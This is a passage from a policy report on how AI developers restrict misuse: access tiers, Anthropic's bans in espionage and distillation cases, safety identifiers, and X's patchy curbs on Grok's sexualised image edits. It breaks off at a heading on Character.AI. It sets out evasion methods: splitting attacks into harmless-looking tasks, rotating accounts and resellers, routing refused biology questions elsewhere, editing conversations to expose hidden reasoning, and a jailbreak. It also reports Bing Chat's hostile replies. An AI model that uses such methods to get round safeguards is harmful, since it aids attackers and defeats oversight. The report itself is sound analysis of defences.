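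Critics can also object to a private company deciding who counts as a defender. OpenAI itself wrote in April that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and proposed objective criteria and more automated decisions. But its later tiers rely heavily on judgement, especially for GPT-6 Cyber, which requires another approval after Red. More discretion may be reasonable for a more dangerous model, but it makes the process harder for outsiders to check.

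OpenAI also earns money from the customers it approves. Forlini reports that the company considers sales of defensive cybersecurity a critical source of revenue. That gives it a reason to be lenient with large customers and to favour firms that sell its products. There is no evidence that OpenAI has approved an unsuitable customer for money. Publishing rejection rates and reasons, without naming applicants, would make such approvals easier to detect.

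Defenders who cannot get access may switch to open-weight models, as Hugging Face did. The developer then loses the customer and any chance to monitor the work. If open-weight models already have an ability, identity checks burden defenders while denying attackers very little. Checks are much easier to justify when only a few models have the ability, as with Astra's most advanced hacking skills.

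The balance changes as other models catch up, so OpenAI needs to revise the tiers regularly. It already lets Blue members use the GPT-6 Sol and Luna models with fewer refusals, but keeps tighter limits on Astra. It has not published what evidence would lead it to relax those limits.

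## Banning accounts: Anthropic's cases of 2025 and 2026

Developers use identity checks to decide who may use a model's riskier abilities, and bans to remove people who already have access. They have banned accounts for uses including political fake news, state espionage and research on dangerous viruses. Disabling an account takes moments, but finding it can take weeks, and a banned user can often open another.

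### From a signal to a ban

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page about the company's misuse investigators, their work usually begins with a signal from detection software, enforcement staff, a partner or a public source. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes cases that began with outside tips. Researchers who track Russia's Wagner Group told the company about an account producing propaganda in the Central African Republic. A tip from OpenAI about repeat offenders on its platform led Anthropic to an account in Kenya.

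Investigators then look for other accounts under the same control. Shared payment methods, matching requests and activity that rises and falls together can link accounts that look unrelated. If the developer bans only one of the accounts, the operator learns that it has been detected and continues with the others.

Staff also examine what the user was doing and try to identify who was behind it. They ban the accounts, warn victims, governments or other AI companies where appropriate, and use their findings to improve the classifiers.

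Anthropic closely examines few of the accounts it bans. *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 11.4 million bans from January to June 2026, or about 63,000 a day, so software must make most of the decisions. Anthropic analysed the techniques behind 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those it knew enough about to assess thoroughly.

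Some misuse has usually happened by the time an account is banned. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, describes users who received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high school student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts. A suspension can cut a long weapons project short, but the user keeps the answers they have already received.

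### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into computer networks, and concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group attacked roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying victims and the authorities.

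The operators had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software also split each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in mainly to choose targets and approve the next stage. At its busiest, the operation sent thousands of requests, often several per second, and this sustained activity eventually led to its detection.

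By then the group had stolen passwords and copied private data. In one intrusion, Claude created a hidden user account that the attackers could use to return. The evidence suggested that the group had passed its access to other teams for longer operations. Banning the group from Claude closed none of these routes into the victims' networks. Only the victims could close them, so the warnings probably mattered as much as the bans.

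In Anthropic's examples, Claude needed one to four hours to find a flaw and use it to get in, and two to six hours to extract and sort a database. An account that investigators missed until the tenth day of the investigation could have completed dozens of these operations. Anthropic did not say how many accounts the group had, when it banned the first one or how long the campaign had run before anyone noticed.

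A developer in this position has a reason to wait before banning the first account. A ban alerts the operators, who may move to accounts that investigators have not yet found, and it ends the chance to learn who the victims are. Anthropic accepted these drawbacks and banned accounts as it found them, to stop some of the attacks sooner.

The bans shut down this group's known accounts, but its methods spread. A year later, Anthropic found that every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals, was working in a similar way. Some used attack software that anyone can download.

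### The distillation campaigns

Distillation means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of covertly distilling Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China.

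The immediate damage was commercial. Anthropic argues that copying also poses a severe longer-term risk, because a copied model can acquire dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. This is plausible, though the company also has a business interest in saying so. The attribution rests mainly on Anthropic's own records, such as internet addresses and technical details that matched particular employees, with some confirmation from industry partners.

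The three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax had over 13 million, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000. The overall average was roughly 670 exchanges per account, which resembles a keen individual's use, but Moonshot's average was much higher because it used only hundreds of accounts. If it had 500, they averaged about 6,800 exchanges each, while the other two companies' accounts averaged about 560. The overall average also counts an account that Anthropic banned after an hour the same as one that ran for months.

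The later campaigns that Anthropic described in September varied even more. The last column in the table is a rough calculation from Anthropic's rounded figures. Zhipu uses the name Z.AI abroad.

| Campaign in 2026 | Accounts | Exchanges | Period | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba at its peak | 3,500 | 3 million | 1 day | 860 |
| Zhipu, collecting Claude's reasoning | 273 | 771,000 | 10 days | 280 |
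| Xiaomi | 1,500 | 400,000 | 20 days | 13 |
| Moonshot, passing its own customers' requests to Claude | 5,380 | 300,000 | 10 days | 6 |

An account that sends six requests a day looks ordinary, and a usage cap would not affect it. The campaign can be detected only by comparing thousands of accounts and finding variations of the same prompt aimed at the same ability. An account that sends 860 requests a day is easier to find because of its volume, and banning it removes much more traffic.

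Many of the accounts belonged to resellers, who sell access to Claude in places where Anthropic does not offer it. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The resellers spread their accounts over Anthropic's own service and several cloud platforms, and replaced each one that Anthropic banned. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes a visit to an office building in Beijing where, according to one occupant, six of about 30 tenants were in this business.

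MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic discovered it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax was responding to a launch rather than a ban, but an operation that can redirect millions of requests in a day can probably also move traffic from a banned account to others faster than investigators can find the next account to ban.

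### Who comes back

All three companies named in February appear again in Anthropic's September report. Moonshot had over 23 million exchanges with Claude between May and July, and DeepSeek had 12.1 million in two weeks of July, about 80 times its February total. MiniMax had set up its own reseller behind a shell company. Better detection may explain part of the increase, and the figures cover different periods, but the bans and publicity had not stopped these companies from using Claude.

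Alibaba ran the largest campaign, with 151 million exchanges from May to July. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

A more dangerous case involved another returning operator, whose platform gave dozens of life scientists, some linked to military institutions, access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Investigators found the platform by tracing a request that a classifier had blocked in May 2026. The request was for help with a grant application for research that could make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. It banned all the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the requests, and informed other AI companies and governments.

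The operator regained access within days, and within weeks it was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. Its customers kept reaching Claude through business services that stored no records. The operator also changed the platform so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Some of the remaining risk therefore moved to other developers, which Anthropic's ban cannot protect.

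Even one person can keep replacing accounts. A person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 of them to mass-produce fake political news. Criminals can also use a company's stolen API credentials instead of their own account, as a lone hacker did for a month in a campaign against European political parties. This traffic appears to come from a legitimate customer, and blocking it also interrupts that customer's business until it gets new credentials.

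A banned user may return even if the developer could learn their name. In June 2025, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a person who went on to kill eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president for global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for AI that software had flagged the account and staff had reviewed it. The staff did not inform the police because they saw no credible and imminent plan of violence.

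OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who open new accounts, but it found the attacker's second account only after the police released the attacker's name, according to WTOP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). O'Leary did not say how the attacker had used the second account, so it is unclear whether finding it earlier would have changed anything. OpenAI has since revised its rules and would now report the first account to the police. For this kind of danger, warning someone who can act in the physical world may matter more than banning the account.

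Bans look more effective against operators who do all their work through one account. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites through a single Claude account, and Anthropic removed the account before the sites had found a real audience. In June 2026 the company banned a surveillance vendor whose product for profiling social media users was still at the pilot stage. Anthropic did not report either operator returning, though it might not have recognised one that did.

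Bans therefore probably remove a large share of the risk from people who are careless, easy to identify or only mildly motivated. They have little lasting effect on a reseller or a government-backed team with spare accounts.

### Cost and intelligence

Defenders of bans reply that replacing accounts takes money and effort. The added cost per exchange depends on how long each account lasts. Suppose a new account costs $20 to set up (an invented price) and handles 860 exchanges a day, as Alibaba's did at their peak. If the developer bans it after five days, replacing it adds about half a cent to each exchange. If the developer bans it after an hour, replacing it adds about 56 cents.

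An operator can hide by sending only six requests a day from each account, but then the same $20 buys only 30 exchanges over five days, at 67 cents each. Good detection thus makes distillation more expensive even when it misses many accounts. Resellers reduce this added cost by selling each account's spare capacity to other customers.

Anthropic also learns from banning accounts. While tracking Alibaba's accounts, it found that some of them carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which showed that the companies used the same resellers. When the biology platform returned, Anthropic learned that the virus research had gone beyond a funding proposal. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of that organisation's accounts together. When it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, it can also demand proof of identity and ban users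 who don't provide it.

In the best documented case of a company giving up, Zhipu stopped trying to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable 5 because the model's cybersecurity safeguards, rather than account bans, spoiled the results. Its employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they considered less well protected.

Anthropic has since made Claude's answers less useful for distillation. Claude summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full. Editing earlier parts of a conversation is a common way to get the model to reveal its hidden reasoning, and from Fable 5.1 on, new API accounts cannot do it. These measures also work on undetected accounts.

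In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data harvested by around 90 to 99%. That would be a far larger cut than the bans appear to have achieved. But a 90% cut in a campaign the size of Alibaba's would still leave about 15 million exchanges, nearly as many as Anthropic attributed to all three companies in February.

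### OpenAI's suspensions and end-user identifiers

When a business serves thousands of people through one API account, a permanent ban cuts them all off. OpenAI has less severe options. Under the cybersecurity checks for its most capable API models, it suspends access to the model for seven days once suspicious activity passes a set threshold. A customer who thinks the suspension is a mistake can ask the support team to lift it sooner.

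OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes another procedure, introduced with GPT-5 and currently aimed at risky biology and chemistry. A customer whose requests repeatedly reach a high risk level gets an error and a warning email. If such requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses access to GPT-5. Someone flagged for hacking, by contrast, loses access at once and normally gets it back after a week.

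A business can choose to label each request to OpenAI with a safety identifier, a code that stays the same for each end user. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends hashing the person's username or email address, which turns it into a scrambled string, so that OpenAI can recognise a returning user without learning who it is. OpenAI can then suspend a single user for suspicious hacking activity, after human review and warnings. If the business doesn't send identifiers, OpenAI may suspend the entire organisation.

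They also allow milder steps. If OpenAI suspects a user, it can hold back an answer while it runs extra checks and release it if they find nothing. If it is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the identifier. OpenAI cannot currently unblock an identifier, so a wrongly blocked individual is in this respect worse off than a company suspended for a week.

The use of identifiers is spreading among AI developers. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* (2026) explains how software that reaches several developers' models through Vercel, a cloud company, can send identifiers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

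A blocked user can get a new identifier by signing up to the app again with a different email address, and OpenAI then treats them as a new user. OpenAI therefore tells businesses to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. Businesses have a reason to comply, because OpenAI can cut off an organisation after repeated violations. But a small app that accepts anyone with an email address may have no good way to keep blocked users out.

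### Wrongful bans

Anthropic's account bans have risen steeply. Anthropic (2025) counted 690,000 in the first half of 2025. No AI Lockout's campaign page on account restrictions, *Public Data. Public Sources*, quotes the company's figure of 1.45 million for the second half. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months.

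Successful appeals rose faster. In the second half of 2025, users filed 52,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans, or about 3%. In the next six months, users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, or almost 11%. Anthropic either made more mistakes or became more willing to correct them.

The rate of wrongful bans probably lies between 0.4% and 11%. The 42,000 reversals amount to about 0.4% of all bans in the period, which is probably too low an estimate because some innocent users never appeal. Applying the 11% figure to all bans would give about 1.2 million mistakes, which is probably too high because innocent people are more likely to appeal than someone running thousands of fake accounts. The figures also cover every kind of violation, including opening an account from an unsupported location, which Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists among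 the grounds for a ban. There are no separate figures for hacking, biology or distillation.

A mistaken ban does more harm when the banned user is a company. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, a complaint from April 2026, a business that seems to work in agriculture reports that it lost access without notice. Its administrators could not see the bills, because Anthropic had blocked their email addresses too. The writer wondered whether conversations about fertilizer had caused the ban, and had received no reply.

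Investigating distillation can also produce false positives. Cornelißen (2026), in *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* ("Distillation accusation against an API customer"), recounts an anonymous post from 24 November. The writer said that Anthropic had accused their company of distilling Claude and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise, although the company trained no models. The writer suspected that the accusation was triggered by the company's automated tests, which run every time it changes its AI settings. The story is unconfirmed. The writer did not publish Anthropic's message, and Anthropic had not commented publicly two days after the post.

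The explanation is plausible, because automated tests send many similar prompts in quick succession, as distillation campaigns do. End-user identifiers would not have helped, because the company itself was the suspect.

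## Restricting one feature: Grok's image editing in January 2026

A developer can respond to misuse by restricting the misused feature, which affects everyone at once, whereas an account ban removes one user at a time. X, the social network formerly called Twitter, restricted a feature in January 2026, after its users had made millions of sexualised images with the chatbot Grok. Many of the images showed real women, and some showed children. Elon Musk's company xAI developed Grok and owned X.

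The harm fell on individuals and was not catastrophic in the way a biological weapon would be. But one public image is enough to humiliate the person in it, so delay allowed harm that deleting the images later could not undo.

### How the surge began

Users could edit images with Grok in several ways. On X, they could tag the @Grok account in a reply to someone's photo, and the account would post the altered picture publicly. X also had an "Edit image" button and a Grok tab, which kept the results out of the public feed. Outside X, people could use the Grok app or Grok.com, including an image and video generator called Grok Imagine.

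X had some warning, since the news site 404 Media reported in May 2025 that Grok would publicly remove women's clothes in images on X. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind such images, cites that article. In August, xAI added a "spicy mode" for adult content. Requests on X to undress people grew through December, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics. On 29 December, X gave users a feature for altering real photos, according to Newswav. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok-generated image of himself in a bikini, and requests multiplied.

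Users did not need a jailbreak, because Grok produced pictures in response to plain requests such as "put her in a bikini". They usually made these requests in replies to other people's posts. For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok's account for any purpose. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those, the user mentioning Grok had not written the original post.

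On 2 January the French government accused Grok of generating "clearly illegal" content. X gave its first official response the next day, according to *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (CSAM is child sexual abuse material). The company said it would suspend users who prompted Grok to make illegal content and work with the police where necessary, but it announced no changes to Grok.

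### How many images there were

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, counted Grok's images using data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. The @Grok account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the previous nine days.

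To estimate how many were sexualised, the reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to detect women and the other to classify whether the image was sexual. People then checked a selection. The reporters concluded that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, used AI to help analyse a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images posted from 29 December to 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results. The sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, including 101 that probably showed children. Scaling up to all 4.6 million images gives an estimate of 3.0 million sexualised images, including 23,338 that probably showed children.

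The two totals differ mainly because the Center included men and children and used a broader definition, under which any picture of a person in swimwear or underwear counted as sexualised. Neither estimate accounts for consent, so both could include pictures that people requested of themselves. The estimate for children is based on only 101 images, so sampling error gives it a plausible range of about 19,000 to 28,000, before allowing for mistakes in judging age.

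A third count, by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, covered 24 hours in early January. Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, according to *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026). The five other leading websites for sexual deepfakes averaged 79 an hour. Tools for making such images had existed for years, but Grok's was free, easy to use and built into a social network, where it posted the results itself.

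All three counts cover only images that the @Grok account posted publicly. They leave out anything made in the app, on the website or with X's editing button.

### The paywall of 9 January

On 9 January (the evening of 8 January in the United States), X limited image generation and editing by the @Grok account to paying subscribers. A free user who asked for an image in a reply got a message offering a subscription instead.

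The paywall covered little beyond those replies. The Verge found in tests that free users could still select an image and click "Edit image" (Tech Brew, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that the separate app also remained free. According to 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit*, anyone who paid $8 a month could still have Grok undress a stranger in a reply that all users could see.

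X argued that the paywall made people accountable because X has subscribers' payment details and can more easily identify those who break the law or its rules. In Campaign Asia's *X removes Grok undressing feature following backlash*, Jonathan Lewis, the head of X in the UK, called this an extra layer of protection and said the ban on revealing edits applied to subscribers too. X also said it permanently suspended people who used prompts to make and share illegal content, and reported them to the police where necessary.

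Critics replied that X was selling the feature instead of stopping the abuse. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said the change turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. Henry Ajder, a deepfakes expert, told Fortune that users can easily give false details and use temporary payment methods, and that identifying someone afterwards does not limit what the model will produce. Users had altered photos of Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children. She said that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified, a status that comes with a subscription, and that the policy left victims and the police to track down offenders.

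The available figures support St. Clair. According to AI Forensics, verified users had requested 22% of Grok's images on X before the paywall, so many users were already willing to make them from accounts tied to a payment. Accountability deters people only if they expect X or the police to act, and many victims told Fortune that X had not answered their reports.

Still, the paywall substantially reduced the number of public images. It would have removed about 78% of them if subscribers kept making as many as before and few people signed up to get around the restriction. It would also have removed about 78% of the harmless ones, because it blocked non-subscribers' requests regardless of content. This also let X introduce it quickly, without a classifier that recognises sexualised edits.

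### The editing block and country blocks of 14 January

X announced its second step on 14 January, saying it had stopped the @Grok account from editing images to show real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis, for subscribers as well as everyone else. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, also quotes X's plan to block all users of the @Grok account and the Grok tab from generating pictures of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing where such images are illegal.

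| Route to Grok's image tools | After 9 January | After 14 January |
|---|---|---|
| Public replies from the @Grok account | Subscribers only | Subscribers only, with no edits of real people into revealing clothing |
| "Edit image" button on X | Free | Still free in tests on 15 January |
| Grok tab on X | No new limit reported | Blocked for such images where they are illegal |
| Grok app and Grok.com | Free | Still undressed people in tests; coverage by country blocks unclear |

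The restrictions had gaps from the start. Matthews (2026) reports in The Washington Times that a free user could still alter images with the editing button on the afternoon of 15 January, and that staff at The Verge could still use Grok to undress people in images. WIRED's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed* describes tests in the UK and the United States in which reporters with free accounts on Grok's website removed the clothing from two images of men. When they tried the app in the UK, it first asked for the user's year of birth, which may keep children from using the tool but does not protect the person in the photo.

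The scope of the country blocks was also unclear. In its statement, X named only the two routes within X, while Campaign Asia reported that the blocks would also cover the app. X did not list the countries where it considered the images illegal. In the UK, the technology secretary had just told Parliament that a law against creating intimate images without consent would come into force that week.

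Blocking by country follows the law where the user appears to be, which may not be where the person in the picture lives. A user in a country without such a law could therefore alter a photo of someone in Britain and send it to people there. Users may also be able to hide their location with a virtual private network, which routes their traffic through another country. SWGfL, a British online safety charity, welcomed any step that reduced harm but objected that X had acted only after the abuse happened.

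Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia blocked it the next day, and the Philippines followed. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks after X announced its second step, so X had a strong reason to stop at least the visible abuse.

Even the editing block on public replies was narrow. Conger and colleagues found that the account then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. X could have used a wider safety margin by refusing every change to the clothing of a real person. That would have stopped subscribers from changing the colour of someone's clothes, which X's rules still allowed. Few people depend on such edits for their work, so false positives would have done far less harm than they do when a classifier interrupts a programmer or biologist.

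### Fewer public images, continued private use

Sexualised images became much rarer in public. AI Forensics had found that 53% of the images the @Grok account posted between 25 December and 1 January showed people in "minimal attire", such as underwear or bikinis. An AI model classified the images, and a manual check of 100 confirmed the proportions. By 13 and 14 January the share was below 10%, and nearly all the remaining requests came from verified users.

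As a rough estimate from these figures, the number of public images showing minimal attire fell by about 96%. Of every 100 images the account posted in late December, about 53 showed minimal attire, and verified users had requested about 22 of the 100. If only those 22 remained and fewer than 10% of them showed minimal attire, about two such images would be left. The true fall could be smaller if subscribers made more images than before or new users subscribed.

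Most of this drop came before X announced its editing block. AI Forensics took the lower share as a sign that X had already added some safeguards. Users may also have become more careful once governments and the press were watching.

To test whether Grok would still make such images, nine Reuters reporters in the United States and the UK submitted photos of themselves and each other fully clothed and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives the results.

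| Round | Prompts | Sexualised images produced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 successful prompts in the first round, the reporters told Grok that the person in the photo was especially vulnerable. In 17, they said they would use the image to degrade the person. One reporter told Grok that a colleague had been abused as a child and did not consent, and still got pictures of him in a bikini. Across the tests, Grok described a request as inappropriate only seven times. In other failed attempts, it returned an error, gave no answer or showed a different person.

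The first round began on the day of X's announcement, when some changes may not have fully taken effect. The second came two weeks later, when such a delay was no longer a good explanation. It is unclear whether Grok improved between the rounds. With so few prompts, a difference this large would arise by chance at least one time in ten even if nothing had changed, and Reuters could not rule out randomness.

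OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly identical prompts every time. This is good evidence that xAI could have made Grok refuse them too. It does not show that the three rivals would refuse every wording, and Campaign Asia notes earlier reports of ChatGPT and Gemini making people's clothing more revealing.

Journalists' tests show what a system will do on request, but not how often people make such requests. AI Forensics came closer to measuring use by analysing 2,000 user conversations with Grok on 19 January. The overwhelming majority showed nudity or sexual activity. Some depicted politicians or people who appeared to be minors, and AI Forensics reported these to French authorities. Its brief does not explain how AI Forensics selected the conversations, so they may not represent Grok's users in general. Many may also have involved fictional adults,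 which xAI allowed.

Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, describes a test for Euronews on 20 January in which Grok, by contrast, refused a request for a sexual image and replied that nobody could reliably make such images with it any more. The refusal is one result in xAI's favour, but a chatbot's description of its own safeguards is poor evidence, and the second round of Reuters tests contradicted Grok's claim a week later.

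The public and private findings are compatible because X had restricted the account that published images automatically, while the editing tools that returned images privately kept working. Ars Technica's *X's half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn't block free image editing* had similarly concluded that the paywall mainly kept Grok from posting harmful images directly on X.

Moving the images out of public view reduced harm, because a woman was less likely to find a sexualised picture of herself under her own post, where her friends and colleagues could see it. But someone could still make the picture privately and then post it or send it to her, and outsiders could not count pictures made this way. The public part of the harm fell sharply, but it is therefore unknown how much of the total harm X removed.

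### What the delay cost

The paywall came nine days after Musk's post on 31 December, and the editing block came fourteen days after the post. Both came about eight months after the first press report in May 2025.

Almost all the images in the published estimates appeared before the first restriction. The New York Times' cautious figure of 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days averages 200,000 a day. If they were spread evenly, X would have prevented about 1.2 million of them by the end of 8 January if it had switched off the public editing feature on 3 January, when it instead warned users not to break the law.

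The main obstacle was probably not technical, since the paywall switched image replies off for most users at once and X could have done the same for everyone while it worked on a filter. This would have followed Microsoft's advice to contain harm within an hour and look for the cause afterwards. However, Musk dismissed calls to curtail Grok as an effort to "suppress free speech", according to Lawfare, although X's rules already banned intimate images made without consent, including AI-generated ones.

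Grok's developer also seems to have had only two or three people on its safety team for most of 2025. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a report of this based on internal documents. X's three annual risk assessments under EU law did not examine Grok. A company that has never listed the ways users can reach a feature is likely to miss some when it restricts that feature in a hurry.

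### Developments since the curbs

In April, X described its policy more broadly, saying it prohibited people from using its tools to undress real people. But in June, WIRED found sexual deepfakes of famous women still hosted on Grok.com, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. The images disappeared after WIRED asked about them. Blocking new images does not remove old ones, so a developer that restricts a feature also has to search for what people have already made with it.

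In July, the security company Mindgard reported a jailbreak, which had previously worked on ChatGPT, that used a simple prompt to make Grok produce sexual and violent images without openly asking for them. Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried the prompt, but Mindgard said repeated attempts could succeed (Axios, *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*). Mindgard's founder thought the technique could be adapted to make deepfakes of real people. The need for a jailbreak suggests that Grok had become harder to misuse than in January, when a plain request was enough, but the comparison is rough because Mindgard's test did not involve editing photos of real people.

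Jess Asato, a Labour member of the British Parliament, is asking a court to require a stronger repair. Users had prompted Grok to make images of her after she criticised Musk and the chatbot. In June she filed a claim at the High Court in London for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, reports that in July she also asked the court to order "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok from making manipulated images of her.

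Such an order would be effective only if it covered every route, which X's January measures did not. xAI could comply by having Grok recognise Asato's face, but this would protect only her and require the company to keep reference images. Having Grok refuse to sexualise any real person would protect everyone without the need for such images.

Regulators have moved more slowly. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January and was still giving updates on it in October (*Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest*, 2026). The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which governs large online platforms, and had not announced an outcome by early December. AI Forensics pointed out in January that the Act covered X but not Grok's separate website and apps. xAI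 therefore faced more legal pressure over Grok on X, where it had restricted image editing most, than over the website and apps, where it had left image editing open.

A new EU ban, which took effect on 2 December, is aimed at the AI tools themselves (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Companies may not offer an AI system in the EU unless it has adequate safeguards against generating child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people who have not consented. Abuse detection is one such safeguard (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). Because the duty applies to the system, a developer cannot meet it by closing a public route to a feature and leaving a private one open.

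Enforcement of the ban depends on national authorities. In November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU the day after the ban began. One day is too short to judge a law, but people can use these sites for edits that Grok refuses.

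Earlier evidence also suggests that demand for such images persists despite new rules. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examines a forum where people ask others to make sexual images of a person they name or show in a picture. After the United States passed the Take It Down Act against such images, the forum's request board received about 3,300 more posts than the researchers' model predicted from similar boards. In a sample of the board's posts, 86% were requests for sexual images made without consent. The statistical evidence for the increase is weak, because a result this extreme would have a one in ten chance of occurring if the law had no effect, but the study found no sign that requests fell.

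## Limiting how much people can use a model: Bing Chat and Character.AI

X restricted what Grok would do with a photo, but a developer can also leave a model's abilities alone and limit how much each person uses it. Microsoft did this with its Bing chatbot in February 2023, and Character.AI did it with users under 18 in October 2025. Bing's replies mostly upset users and embarrassed Microsoft. Neither case involved catastrophic misuse, but families blamed Character.AI's chatbots for serious harm to children, including a death.

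### Bing Chat in February 2023

Microsoft opened its new chatbot to a limited group of testers on 7 February 2023. Within days, people who talked to it at length were getting hostile or emotional replies. Prakash (2023) describes an exchange in which the bot wrote that it felt "betrayed and angry" after a user turned out to be a Washington Post journalist. TweakTown's *Microsoft slaps limitations on Bing Chat after AI produces concerning answers* describes another in which the bot called a user an "enemy" after a series of questions and asked them to stop talking to it.

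On the morning of 17 February, Microsoft was still considering limits. By the end of the day it had capped chats at 5 turns a session and 50 a day, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now has some hard daily and session turn limits*. A turn is one question from the user and one reply. Microsoft could act this quickly because a cap only requires counting messages, not retraining the model, building a classifier or identifying users.

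Capping the length of conversations suited this fault because a language model produces each reply by continuing the text of the conversation so far, including its own earlier answers. A strange answer therefore makes further strange answers more likely, and a user who deliberately provokes the model adds to the effect. Microsoft said that long sessions confused the model. *Microsoft’s Bing AI Chatbot Is Now Limited To 50 Turns Per Day* describes how Bing ended the session at the fifth turn and asked the user to start a new topic. The next session began without the earlier text, so the confusion could not carry over.

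O'Brien and colleagues classify session resets and caps on prompts as different measures, and Microsoft had introduced both. The session limit probably had the larger effect, because someone who used all 50 daily turns had to spread them over at least ten sessions, each too short for the fault to build up. It was also hard to get around, because starting a new topic to keep chatting cleared the text that caused the fault.

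Microsoft argued that the caps had little effect on users. Tom's Guide's *Bing with ChatGPT is getting limited to just 5 questions per session* quotes the company's claim that most people found their answer within five turns. Testers still asked for longer chats. Five days after introducing the caps, Microsoft raised them to 6 turns a session and 60 a day, according to Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions*. By 25 March the caps were 20 turns a session and 200 a day, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023).

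Microsoft published no count of disturbing replies before and after the caps, so it is unclear how much the caps helped. They did not change the model, and a short conversation could still produce disturbing replies. Microsoft raised the session limit from five turns to 20 in five weeks, which suggests either that it had improved the model or that the first limit was stricter than necessary.

### Character.AI's limit for under-18s

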